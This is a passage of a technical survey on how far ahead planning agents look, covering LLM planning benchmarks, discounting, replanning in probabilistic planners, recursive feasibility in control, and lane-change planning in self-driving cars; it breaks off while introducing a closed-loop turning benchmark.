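Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. The clearest evidence that such models can plan comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 360 new puzzles with the rules of an international planning competition, gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234.

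Two of the puzzle types contain these traps. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a corridor and cannot go back for a tool he has passed, so heading straight for the goal can make it unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved all 45 of these puzzles, while the conventional planners solved between 15 and 38. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Both models solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, while the best planner solved 22. These results contradict any broad claim that step-by-step reasoning cannot produce a plan. However, the models wrote complete plans before making any moves, so they could take back a bad move while reasoning, whereas an agent that acts as it goes may already have made it.

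Language models do not always base their choices on the future moves they write out in their reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 models whose full reasoning was accessible, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, play four-in-a-row. They reconstructed the moves and replies that each model considered, then tried to predict the moves it chose. For every model they could fit, a formula that rated only the position after the model's own next move predicted better than one that used the whole tree of moves and replies.

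An experiment on three of the models supports this. When Chen and colleagues deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move, the models switched to another move in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead too lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The study covers a single game, and its short-sighted formula partly accounts for the future, because it gives credit for three pieces in a row, which are valuable mainly for the next move. The researchers also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that predicts them badly.

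Other evidence suggests that a model can internally represent which action is better in the long run and still choose a worse one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in a small maze and a simulated web shop. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to the models' internal activations and used it to estimate which action had the better long-run result. In the maze, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, while the reverse happened in fewer than 2%. In the shop, the probe alone was right in 40% to 44% of situations, and the model alone in 8% to 13%.

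A probe can pick up information that the model does not use, so these figures alone do not show that the information affects the model's choices. Luo and colleagues therefore also shifted the activations in directions associated with better outcomes, which raised one model's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. At least in these small models, some short-sighted choices seem to come from a failure to use information about the future that the models already contain.

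Judging whether a goal is still reachable may be a separate skill from predicting what an action will do. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning questions to models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change, but helped little with questions about which states could be reached or what every successful plan must include. Keeping written lists of visited states and dead ends gave no better overall accuracy than ordinary reasoning in seven of the eight models for which this set-up worked. An agent built on such a model could correctly predict that buying the ticket leaves 590 dollars and still fail to recognize that the trip is now impossible. The study did not include the largest models, so it does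 not directly conflict with the planning results of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Early commitment is still common in the failed runs of agents that act as they go. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, includes a manual review of 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro. In 38 of them, the agent had settled too early on an inferior strategy. The review did not cover successful runs, so it does not show how often early commitment leads to failure.

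*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the constructed traps among tests on models from late 2026. The agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can block the very change it needs. In one story, a dance needs a dragon head that somebody may have left behind, and the agent can go back and load it onto the van. A photograph taken after the van left has a 70% probability of showing the head still in the hall, and if the agent sees that, it can no longer load the head. Reading the photograph first therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%, although it looks like a harmless next step because gathering information usually is.

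Zhang ran 30 such stories 12 times with each model and computed the best possible play exactly.

| Model | Read the trap record | Succeeded (best possible: 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 45% |

GPT-4o mini, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' study, did worst, and all the newer models did better. The improvement was uneven, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell into the trap twice as often as Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same family. Sonnet also wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku, but Zhang did not control for the length of reasoning and so can't say whether writing less made Sonnet do worse.

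The three models in the middle of the table understood the rule. They played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, and after reading a trap record they usually gave up the blocked change or predicted that it would fail. In one case, Haiku calculated a 60% chance of success if it acted at once. It also noted that an unfavourable record would make the task impossible, which left a 30% chance if it read first. It then read the record without comparing the two numbers.

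One sentence in the rules, saying that reading can make some changes impossible, cut these models' trap readings by a third to a half. Putting the same reminder under every record cut the rates to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, even though it did not identify the dangerous record. The models could evidently work out the consequence but often did not do so before acting. The stories are artificial, the rates changed when Zhang reworded the rule, and the test did not include the strongest models of its time. But it shows that several models from late 2026 still took a harmless-looking step into a trap they could recognise.

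## How far ahead to plan and how soon to plan again

An agent can avoid many of these traps by looking further ahead, but it can't look ahead indefinitely. It has to set a planning horizon, which is the number of future steps it considers when choosing its current step, and a commitment length, which is the number of steps it carries out before it plans again.

A designer can set how far ahead an agent plans separately from how many steps it takes before planning again. FLARE looks up to three steps ahead and *HaM-World* (2026), a method for controlling simulated machines, plans six, but both commit to only one step at a time. In an example from *How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of when to charge and discharge energy stores, the operator plans over 36 time periods and acts on the first 24 before planning again.

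Planning too short a distance ahead and replanning too rarely also cause different failures. An agent that plans only as far as the next purchase will buy the late flight to the hearing, even if it plans again after every click. An agent that plans the whole trip and then carries it out without replanning may book the room after the airline has cancelled the flight.

### How discounting shortens the horizon

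A horizon need not be a sharp cut-off. Many systems discount later rewards instead, multiplying each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay:

value = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + ⋯

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a goal worth 1 that is 30 steps away has a present value of 0.9^30, or about 0.04. With a factor of 0.99, its present value is about 0.74. Suppose an immediate gain of 0.05 would put that goal out of reach. An agent with a factor of 0.9 would take the gain, but an agent with a factor of 0.99 would not. A better model of the world would not change either choice if both agents already predict the loss of the goal perfectly. The agent's planning horizon is roughly the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for the first agent and 100 for the second.

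Discounting can also make an agent choose a riskier route to the same goal. Suppose one route takes 30 steps and always succeeds, while another takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, the safe route is worth 0.04 and the risky one 0.21. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.74 and the risky one 0.54, so the agent would choose the safe route.

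A third effect is procrastination. If the agent can collect 0.005 at every step it stays where it is, then with a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 0.05, slightly more than setting out for the goal. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent never sets out. The goal stays reachable unless there is a deadline, in which case the agent loses it by waiting.

Discounting keeps the value of an endless task finite, and a factor of 0.9 is right if each step carries a 10% chance that the run ends and nothing more can be gained. But a user who has to be at a hearing tomorrow does not value arriving any less because the booking takes 30 steps. P*, the best achievable probability of reaching the goal, gives the goal full weight however many steps it takes.

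### When a longer horizon makes the plan worse

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning as far ahead as the computer can manage is best only if the agent's model of the world is exact. If the agent has estimated the model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged over the longer horizon.

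Their explanation is the one statisticians give for overfitting, where a very flexible curve follows the noise in the data. With a longer horizon, more policies can come out best, including some that look good only because of errors in the model. Shortening the horizon removes many of these, but it also makes the agent ignore some real consequences. The less data the agent has, the more often this tradeoff is worthwhile.

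Errors also build up along a plan, because one wrong prediction can make the later ones wrong too. *HaM-World* tests this by varying the planning horizon while keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at 6 steps, although planning took three to five times as much computation. Replanning after each step limits the buildup of errors, because each new plan starts from a real observation, but the agent still chooses that step based on the whole forecast.

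A single planning horizon may not suit every situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how fast its model's errors grow around each state and plans less far ahead where they grow quickly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest error on the next step was the worst at reaching distant goals, so next-step error was a poor basis for choosing among them. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took in, so the cause is uncertain.

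How far ahead an agent should plan depends on the decision. For energy storage, *How long is long enough?* defines a planning horizon as long enough if the decisions the operator is about to carry out would stay optimal whatever prices did after the horizon ends. Planning further ahead would not improve those decisions. For the flight purchase, a plan that stops at the confirmation number is too short, but one that runs until the hearing starts at 9:00 is long enough, because nothing after that affects which ticket is right.

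A trap may lie 30 steps away when the model is reliable for only ten. The shorter horizon is then better on average, according to Jiang and colleagues' result, but an agent using that horizon cannot see a trap so far ahead.

### What distant goals require of an agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem covers agents that someone can direct to many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as the steps of a repair. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then work out how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability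 P, the estimate of P is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a robot's gripper holds a part. The experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals, holding the part at most r times in n attempts or holding it more than r times. A competent robot pursues the more likely goal. The experimenter raises r until the robot's choice changes, and the value of r at that point shows roughly how often the gripper works. This information can only have come from the robot's policy.

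For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle 10 sub-goals, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. The agent's policy must encode the same information as a simulator, even if the agent doesn't contain a separate one.

The result is the reverse for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about these probabilities can be learned from the choices of an agent that is optimal at every goal its very next action must achieve. Such an agent might still have a model, but its success at immediate goals is no evidence of one. A long record of well-chosen single steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent could foresee a dead end.

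The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes dead ends, the case that matters here. It is also weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and 100 sub-goals, the permitted error is 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat a 1% risk as impossible.

### Planning again after a surprise

If foresight is unreliable, the agent could plan roughly and make a new plan whenever something goes wrong. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the program that made this approach famous by winning the first international competition in probabilistic planning in 2004. Actions in the competition had uncertain results, and most entrants calculated with the probabilities. FF-Replan discarded them:

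1. It replaces each uncertain action with one that always has its most likely result.
2. It gives this simplified problem to FF, a fast conventional planner, which returns a complete plan.
3. It follows the plan until the world differs from the prediction.
4. It then plans again from the new state, with the same simplification.

It therefore plans all the way to the goal and follows that plan until an action has an unexpected result. A later version lets FF plan as if the agent could choose which of an action's possible results occurs. In tests after the 2006 competition, that version outperformed every entrant.

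Most of the competition problems suited this method. When a robot arm drops a block on the table, FF-Replan makes a new plan and picks the block up. The method did worse on a driving problem with dead ends, where only some roads have spare tyres and a car with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. In a similar problem, the driver can phone for a spare at a cost, which removes the dead ends, and both versions succeeded in all 30 trials.

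Replanning looks for a route from wherever the agent is, so it cannot help once R is 0. It also starts too late in the first driving problem, where the surprise that prompts a new plan is the flat tyre itself. Using the probabilities did not guarantee success either. In a problem where putting down a block can blow up the table, the competition version of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 of 30 trials and the later version in 5, but no other entrant succeeded in any. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most of the competition's problems had been too easy to expose the weakness of their own program.

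They also tried a partial remedy. Before each real action, the agent simulated every option many times, using FF-Replan to choose the later steps, and compared the average results. This greatly improved performance on a later set of exploding-block problems.

### The short road without spare tyres

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when discarding the probabilities does harm. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, an informal summary of their analysis, lists the conditions. The goal must be reachable by more than one route, and the agent's choice must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end that one choice makes more likely than another, although either choice could still lead to the goal.

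In their smallest example, a person is stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but ends in a fatal fall 40% of the time. FF-Replan simplifies the problem by keeping only the likelier result of climbing, a safe descent, so its plan is to climb down.

The triangle tireworld extends this to a whole journey, in which a car has to drive from one corner of a triangular road map to another. *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*, by Trevizan and Veloso, gives the rules. Every move causes a flat tyre with probability 0.5. The car cannot move with a flat, and it can change the tyre only where there is a spare. The shortest road follows one side of the triangle and has no spares. A road along the other two sides is twice as long but has a spare at every stop.

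In problem n, the shortest road takes 2n moves. A flat tire on any move but the last strands the car, so it succeeds with probability 0.5^(2n − 1). A flat on the last move doesn't matter because the car has already arrived.

| Problem | Moves on the shortest road | Chance of arriving | Moves on the safe road | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 100% |
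| 3 | 6 | 3.1% | 12 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2% | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 40 | 100% |

Only one policy always gets the car to its destination, and every other policy succeeds at most half the time. P* therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 or less as soon as the car takes the short road, before any tyre is flat. If the first move goes well, the situation matches the plan, so FF-Replan does not replan.

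A deadline can change which route is better. If the car in problem 3 had to arrive within six moves, the safe road would certainly fail, and the best available option would have a 3.1% chance of success.

Trevizan and Veloso solved large versions of the problem by measuring the horizon in probability instead of steps. Their planner works through likely futures in detail, however long they are, and uses a rough estimate for those whose probability falls below a threshold. It reached the goal in all 50 attempts at every size tested, up to problem 60. A version that looked eight steps ahead in every direction succeeded in about 40 of 50 attempts from problem 10 onwards. UCT, a standard form of the tree search that FLARE also uses, succeeded every time up to problem 25 but only 4 times in 50 at problem 60. The threshold needed tuning. In a second experiment, the best setting again succeeded in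 every attempt, but three others succeeded in between 19 and 40 of 50 at the largest size.

### A simplification that solves the problem

Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, found that an agent can solve the tireworld without reasoning about probabilities. If the planner assumes that every move causes a flat tyre, it sees no way to continue from a stop without a spare, so only the safe road reaches the goal. This gives the optimal policy at every problem size. The program is otherwise the same as FF-Replan, so the whole gain comes from this assumption.

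Pineda and Zilberstein chose a simplification automatically by running every possible one on the smallest problem of each type, simulating the results and keeping the one that reached the goal most often. For the tireworld this took seconds, and the choice also worked on the larger problems. Their copy of the original FF-Replan solved the tireworld too, but by luck, because flat and intact tyres are equally likely there and the program happened to break the tie in favour of the flat.

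Assuming the worst does not always work. In a travel problem from the same set, each journey needs a final step that usually fails but that the agent can repeat. A planner that assumes failure finds no way to complete a journey, and the planners that kept only the most likely result of each step failed in almost every round. The simplification chosen by simulation succeeded in every round. The two problems suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a planner should assume that an irreversible mishap will happen and that a step it can retry will eventually work.

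No single simplification was good enough for the exploding blocks problem. Pineda and Zilberstein got their best result, 252 successes in 500 rounds, by letting the planner consider up to three departures from the assumed outcomes. The plain replanners succeeded in at most 200 rounds.

### Commitment length in language-model agents

A language-model agent that lacks information can either guess the missing facts and write a complete plan, or act only on what it has seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these "aggressive" and "conservative" strategies on 100 mazes of nine rooms. The agent knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms were connected. A conservative agent planned as far as a room it had not yet explored, looked around and extended the plan. An aggressive agent assumed a full map, planned all the way to the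 coin and planned again only when the environment rejected a move.

Some of the aggressive agents were also given statistics about the mazes, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The conservative agents were never given them, because acting on a probable but unseen door would be a guess. The table averages the results of three models (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) when they wrote the plans themselves. All of them found the coin in at least 99% of the mazes.

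| Strategy | Failed attempts per maze | Model calls per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Without statistics, guessing saved about half a call per maze and caused nearly three failed attempts. When the models had statistics, guessing saved more than 40% of the calls. The pattern was similar in a simulated household, where the models could use common sense about where people keep things. Qwen averaged 3.7 calls and 2.7 failed attempts when it guessed, compared with 5.9 calls and 0.1 failed attempts when it did not.

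A failed attempt in these mazes is only a rejected move that leaves the agent where it was, and nothing in the mazes could put the coin out of reach. Huang and colleagues still describe fewer failed attempts as safety. In a setting where one failed attempt in ten lost the goal, the aggressive agent would keep the goal within reach in roughly 74% of runs without statistics and 85% with them, and the conservative agent would do so in more than 99%. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing where a wrong step is easy to undo, as on a familiar website, and caution where it is not, as in a laboratory procedure. They have not tested this advice in either setting.

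The models also relied too heavily on the statistics. In a variant where the model describes the maze in a formal language and a conventional planner finds the route, the models wrote likely connections into the description almost as if they were facts. Gemini sometimes added back a connection it had already found to be missing. With the statistics, it made 0.79 failed moves per maze that contradicted information it already had, up from 0.47 without them. The statistics were exact because they came from the same 100 mazes, so the experiment does not measure the harm that inaccurate ones would do.

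*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case for committing to long plans. The agents in the study answered questions by calling tools that look up data. Those that wrote a full plan first and revised it only when necessary did as well as those that decided on one call at a time, and used between a third and a half of the tokens. This held for longer and more branching questions and for less reliable tools.

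Looking something up normally changes nothing, so an agent that takes a bad step wastes effort but can try again. That makes these tasks more like the dropped blocks than the tireworld. The comparison also changes both settings at once, because the agent that writes a full plan looks further ahead and commits for longer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on similar questions, agents that committed to one step at a time did better when they looked further ahead. Perhaps looking further ahead made up for what the full-plan agents lost by checking less often.

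### A short horizon that keeps the goal reachable

Control engineers have long had to work with short planning horizons, because a controller in a factory or vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to plan. In their standard method, model predictive control, the controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Used alone, this method can steer the system into a state where every available action breaks some limit, such as a maximum temperature. To prevent this, engineers can restrict the controller to plans that end in a safe set, which is a set of states that a known fallback rule can keep the system in indefinitely without breaking any limit.

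Suppose the controller has an acceptable plan of H steps, a_1 to a_H, which ends in the safe set. After it carries out a_1, the remaining steps a_2 to a_H, followed by one step of the fallback rule, form another acceptable plan, which also has H steps and ends in the safe set. The controller may find a better plan, but it will always have at least one, because the same reasoning applies after every later step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

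For an agent with a goal, the safe set must contain only states with a known route to a goal state. In the hearing example, the agent could look only one purchase ahead, provided it checks that the remaining money covers the cheapest known bookings it still needs. The 310-dollar ticket fails because it leaves 10 dollars too little, and the 420-dollar flight passes. The useless 300-dollar ticket also passes, so the check keeps the goal within reach but doesn't prevent wasted spending. Because the check is a condition on plans and not a term in the score, no discount factor can outweigh it.

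Such a check does not guarantee progress. An agent with no deadline could pass it by doing nothing forever, so a designer must also require each plan to bring the goal closer. A deadline forces some progress. Just before sales for the evening flight close, waiting would leave the agent with no way to reach the goal, so only buying the ticket passes the check.

The safe set can be hard to find. In the tireworld, a car that looks one move ahead will always arrive if it accepts only moves that keep it on the safe road, whether or not a tyre goes flat. But somebody must already know which road is safe, and a spare at the next stop is not enough if the stops beyond it have none. Working out the whole set can be as hard as solving the original problem, although a single reliable fallback route is often enough to start with. If every route is risky, the agent has to accept some probability of failure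 or ask the user.

The guarantee also holds only if the agent's predictions are right. If the agent buys the 420-dollar flight and the last affordable room then sells out, it can no longer meet the goal, even though the purchase passed the check. Engineers handle this by requiring a plan to work for every disturbance within a stated range. The agent can do the same by reserving a refundable room before it buys the flight.

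## How self-driving cars lose the route

A self-driving car usually plans its exact path only a few seconds ahead, but it may have to start changing lanes more than a kilometre before an exit. A planner that scores only those few seconds will stay in the fast lane too long, because that lane scores better until the exit is close.

Missing an exit rarely puts the destination out of reach unless there is a deadline, because the car can usually leave at the next exit and drive back. Without a deadline, the mistake adds minutes to the trip, which can be compared directly with the minutes that the fast lane saves.

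### The chance of reaching an exit in time

*Estimating the Probability that a Vehicle Reaches a Near-Term Goal State* (Mehr and Eskandarian, 2021) calculates how likely a car is to cross one or more lanes before a given point on a motorway. It assumes that all cars in a lane drive at the same constant speed and that the distances between them vary at random. The car moves over as soon as it is beside a gap of at least a minimum length, and each lane change takes a fixed time. No other car changes lanes.

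For two lanes, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the distance the car covers during the lane change itself. The rest is the distance in which it can look for a gap.
2. Multiply this by |1 − v₂/v₁|, where v₁ is the car's speed and v₂ the speed of the other lane. The result is how far the car moves relative to the traffic beside it.
3. Add the minimum gap. The car succeeds if a stretch of the other lane of this total length contains a large enough gap.

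A long approach to an exit offers fewer chances to change lanes than it seems to. Suppose the exit is 2 km away, the car drives at 110 km/h, the next lane moves at 100 km/h and a lane change takes 3 seconds. The car then has 1,908 m to look for a gap, but it moves only 173 m relative to the other lane. If 1,200 cars an hour use that lane, they are 83 m apart on average, so the car passes about two of them.

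With more lanes, the car has to find several gaps in turn. The model considers every point x at which the car might complete its second-to-last lane change:

P(success) = ∫ p(x) · P₂(d − x) dx, for x from 0 to d.

Here d is the distance to the exit, p(x) is the probability density of completing the second-to-last lane change at x, and P₂(d − x) is the chance of completing the last one in the remaining distance. If the car completes the second-to-last change late, it has less distance for the last one and is less likely to complete it.

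Mehr and Eskandarian compared the model with 51 runs of a commercial traffic simulator. The average error was 3.1 percentage points for two lanes, 5.4 for three and 5.5 for four. The model was least accurate in very light and very heavy traffic. It also failed when both lanes moved at the same average speed. In the model, the car then stays beside the same gap, so a longer approach does not help. But in the simulator, a longer approach still raised the chance of success because individual cars drove at different speeds.

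The probability applies to a driver who keeps the same speed while looking for a gap. Most drivers slow down, as Mehr and Eskandarian point out, and this changes their chances. The model therefore estimates success under one policy, and the best policy may do better.

### Six seconds saved, nineteen lost

Suppose the fast lane moves at 110 km/h and the exit lane at 80 km/h. Staying in the fast lane for another 500 m saves about 6 seconds, but it cuts the chance of making the exit from 99% to 95%. If a missed exit means an 8-minute detour, the expected loss is

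(0.99 − 0.95) × 480 seconds ≈ 19 seconds.

Staying therefore adds about 13 seconds to the trip on average. It would be better only if the detour took less than two and a half minutes, because 4% of 150 seconds is the 6 seconds that staying saves. A car that stays in the fast lane still makes the exit in 95 trips out of 100 and arrives 6 seconds sooner, so a program that learned from a handful of trips would probably learn, wrongly, to stay.

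The calculation needs accurate probabilities. Mehr and Eskandarian's model is off by about four percentage points on average, roughly the difference between 99% and 95%, so it could not reliably guide this choice unless its errors are smaller near 100%.

Now suppose the passengers want to catch the last ferry of the day and have 5 minutes to spare. Missing the exit adds an 8-minute detour and makes them miss the ferry, so it is a goal loss. They lose whatever catching the ferry is worth to them, rather than 480 seconds. Staying in the fast lane lowers their chance of catching the ferry by four percentage points, and the 6 seconds it saves are worthless because the passengers would only spend them waiting at the dock.

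### An expected cost for every lane position

In *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg (2023) describe a router that makes this comparison across a whole city. They developed it for lorries and for Nuro's delivery robots. The router divides every lane into short cells and calculates the expected cost of getting from each cell to the destination, assuming the car chooses well from there on. The cost is zero at the destination and infinite in any cell from which the car cannot reach it.

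In each cell, the car can stay in its lane or try to change. An attempt over ℓ metres succeeds with probability

f = 1 − e^(−αℓ),

where α is the average number of successful lane changes per metre of trying. The expected cost of an attempt is the cost of driving through the cell, plus f times the cost of continuing in the new lane (including a small charge for the change itself), plus 1 − f times the cost of continuing in the old one. The router compares this with the cost of staying and chooses the cheaper action.

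The result is a policy that gives the best action from every cell, instead of a single planned path. If a lorry blocks a lane change, the car doesn't need a new plan, because the policy already covers the lane it is still in. The car can change lanes anywhere that still lets it reach the destination.

The value of α can change the car's route. In one test on a real street map, Jones and colleagues set α to 0.00128, which gives an attempted lane change a 12% chance of success over 100 m. The router chose an 859-metre loop with no lane changes. With α at 0.01, the chance rose to 63%, and the router chose a 125-metre route with one lane change.

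The invented motorway example fits an α of about 0.0032. If the car starts trying 1,430 m before the exit, it misses the exit 1% of the time. If it starts at 930 m, it misses 5% of the time, and at 430 m, 25%. Each further 500 m in the fast lane saves the same 6 seconds but multiplies the risk by five. On average, the added risk loses the car 19 seconds for the first delay and 96 seconds for the second.

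The formula also gives the best place to start. Let D be the length of the detour in seconds and s the time saved per metre in the fast lane. Starting too early wastes time in the slow lane, while starting too late makes the detour more likely. The total expected cost is lowest at a distance of

x = (1/α) · ln(1 + αD/s)

from the exit. In the example, s is 0.012 seconds per metre, so the car should start trying about 1,510 m before the exit, and it will then miss the exit in about 0.8% of trips. Doubling the detour to 16 minutes moves the starting point back by only about 215 m, because every additional 215 m halves the risk.

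If missing the last turn made the destination unreachable, the miss would have an infinite cost. Every cell with any chance of missing the turn would then have an infinite expected cost too, so a 1% risk and a 50% risk would have the same expected cost. Jones and colleagues avoid this by adding a "forced" lane change, which always succeeds but carries a large, finite penalty. On the road, the car can treat this lane change as mandatory and stop until there is a gap. Jones and colleagues often prefer to let the car miss the turn, because on real roads it can generally still reach its destination. Where it cannot, a planner could compare the probabilities of success first and the costs second, as Kolobov and colleagues propose for climbing Everest.

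The router is fast because it uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The variant works here only if no possible outcome of the best action leaves the car with a higher expected cost than before. A missed exit with a long detour violates this condition, so the method has to cap the penalty for a forced lane change. In the motorway example, the cap is about 10 seconds, although the real detour takes 480. With a 10-second penalty, the best place to start changing lanes is only about 410 m before the exit, and the car would fail to find a gap in 27% of trips.

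Without the limit, the router can plan a loop that brings the car back for another attempt, but it needs a slower, more general method. On a map of Mountain View, California, with 666,000 cells, the fast method took 0.4 seconds and the general method took 1.7 seconds. The general method used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives later steps less weight, so a calculation that counted the whole detour would probably take longer.

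### Lane changes at fixed points

A car can also lose time, or crash, because it follows a plan too rigidly. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found this fault in Roach, an earlier program trained by reinforcement learning to drive in a simulator. A separate route planner chose Roach's lanes in advance, including exactly where to change lanes. A training run ended if the car strayed more than 3.5 m from the chosen lane.

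If another car was in the way at the chosen point, Roach was supposed to stop and wait for it to pass. Stopping in the middle of a motorway is dangerous, and Roach often failed to stop and so hit the other car. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the leading rule-based planners have the same weakness. The passengers need to be in the right lane by the exit, but Roach was trained as if getting there 400 m rather than 600 m before it, an arbitrary detail of the plan, were part of the goal.

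Jaeger and colleagues trained their own program, CaRL, with a simpler reward. At each step, CaRL earns the share of the route it completed in that step, reduced by a factor for minor violations such as speeding. A collision ends the run, so CaRL can earn nothing more. The reward does not specify a lane.

CaRL still received a picture of the precomputed route, and it mostly followed the line in the picture even though it no longer had to. The researchers then removed the line everywhere except inside junctions, so CaRL had to choose its own lane on the road between them.

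In an early version, the rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the rate of wrong turns rose from zero to 0.30. The average share of the route completed fell from 94% to 63%. The researchers had also given the program a wider and coarser view of its surroundings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing the line. With 30 times as much training and larger batches of data, CaRL completed 82% of the route on average.

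Missed motorway exits remained one of CaRL's two most common failures. Jaeger and colleagues do not say why, but the car may learn about the exit too late. It sees 78 m ahead, which it covers in 3.5 seconds at 80 km/h, and the image it receives shows the route only at the junction. A program that has to choose its own lane needs to know which exit it will take early enough to change lanes.

### A lane change blocked by eight centimetres

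In other cases, the planner has the right route and enough time but rejects a necessary step. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults in Baidu Apollo, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. Their tool generated 20,635 simulated test cases and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. The search was biased towards dangerous situations, so these numbers do not measure how often Apollo fails in ordinary traffic.

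One fault, listed as Bug 6, stopped the car from reaching its destination lane. The car was in the rightmost of four lanes and had to get to the leftmost. Apollo planned the correct sequence of lanes and then checked whether each pair was close enough for a lane change. The centres of two lanes could be no further apart than half the width of each lane plus a margin of 0.3 m:

1.75 m + 1.75 m + 0.3 m = 3.8 m.

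The measured distance was 3.88 m, so Apollo drew no path into the next lane, and the car stopped without completing its trip. Only the planner's rule put the goal out of reach, since nothing in the road prevented the lane change. After Kim and colleagues patched the software, the car changed lanes and drove on.

Apollo did not alert the driver that it could not make the lane change, although its internal messages contained an error about the failed plan. With that information, a person could have taken over.

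In Bug 5, Apollo's attempt to recover from a failed lane change left the car permanently stuck. The car had to change lanes and then turn right at a stop sign. Apollo makes a car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the part of the program that handles stop signs can remove a stop sign's wall. When the lane change failed, Apollo calculated a new route and erased its planning history. By then, the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so the program classified the situation as ordinary driving along a lane and did not remove the wall.

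FF-Replan starts each new plan from a complete description of the current state, but Apollo's new plan omitted the fact that the car was still dealing with a stop sign. Kim and colleagues patched this fault too and saw no side effects in further simulations.

### Good plans on recorded scenes, failed turns on the road

Many newer driving systems are single neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Developers compare them mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a model one moment from a recorded human drive and scores the 4-second plan it produces. The model never has to continue driving from where its plan would put the car. In a closed-loop test, the simulator instead carries out the plan and generates new camera images from wherever the car ends up.

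*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of test on one of the simplest manoeuvres, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. Its 269 turns come from three photorealistic simulators built from recordings of real drives. A model fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light does not count as a failure, because the benchmark measures only the ability to turn.

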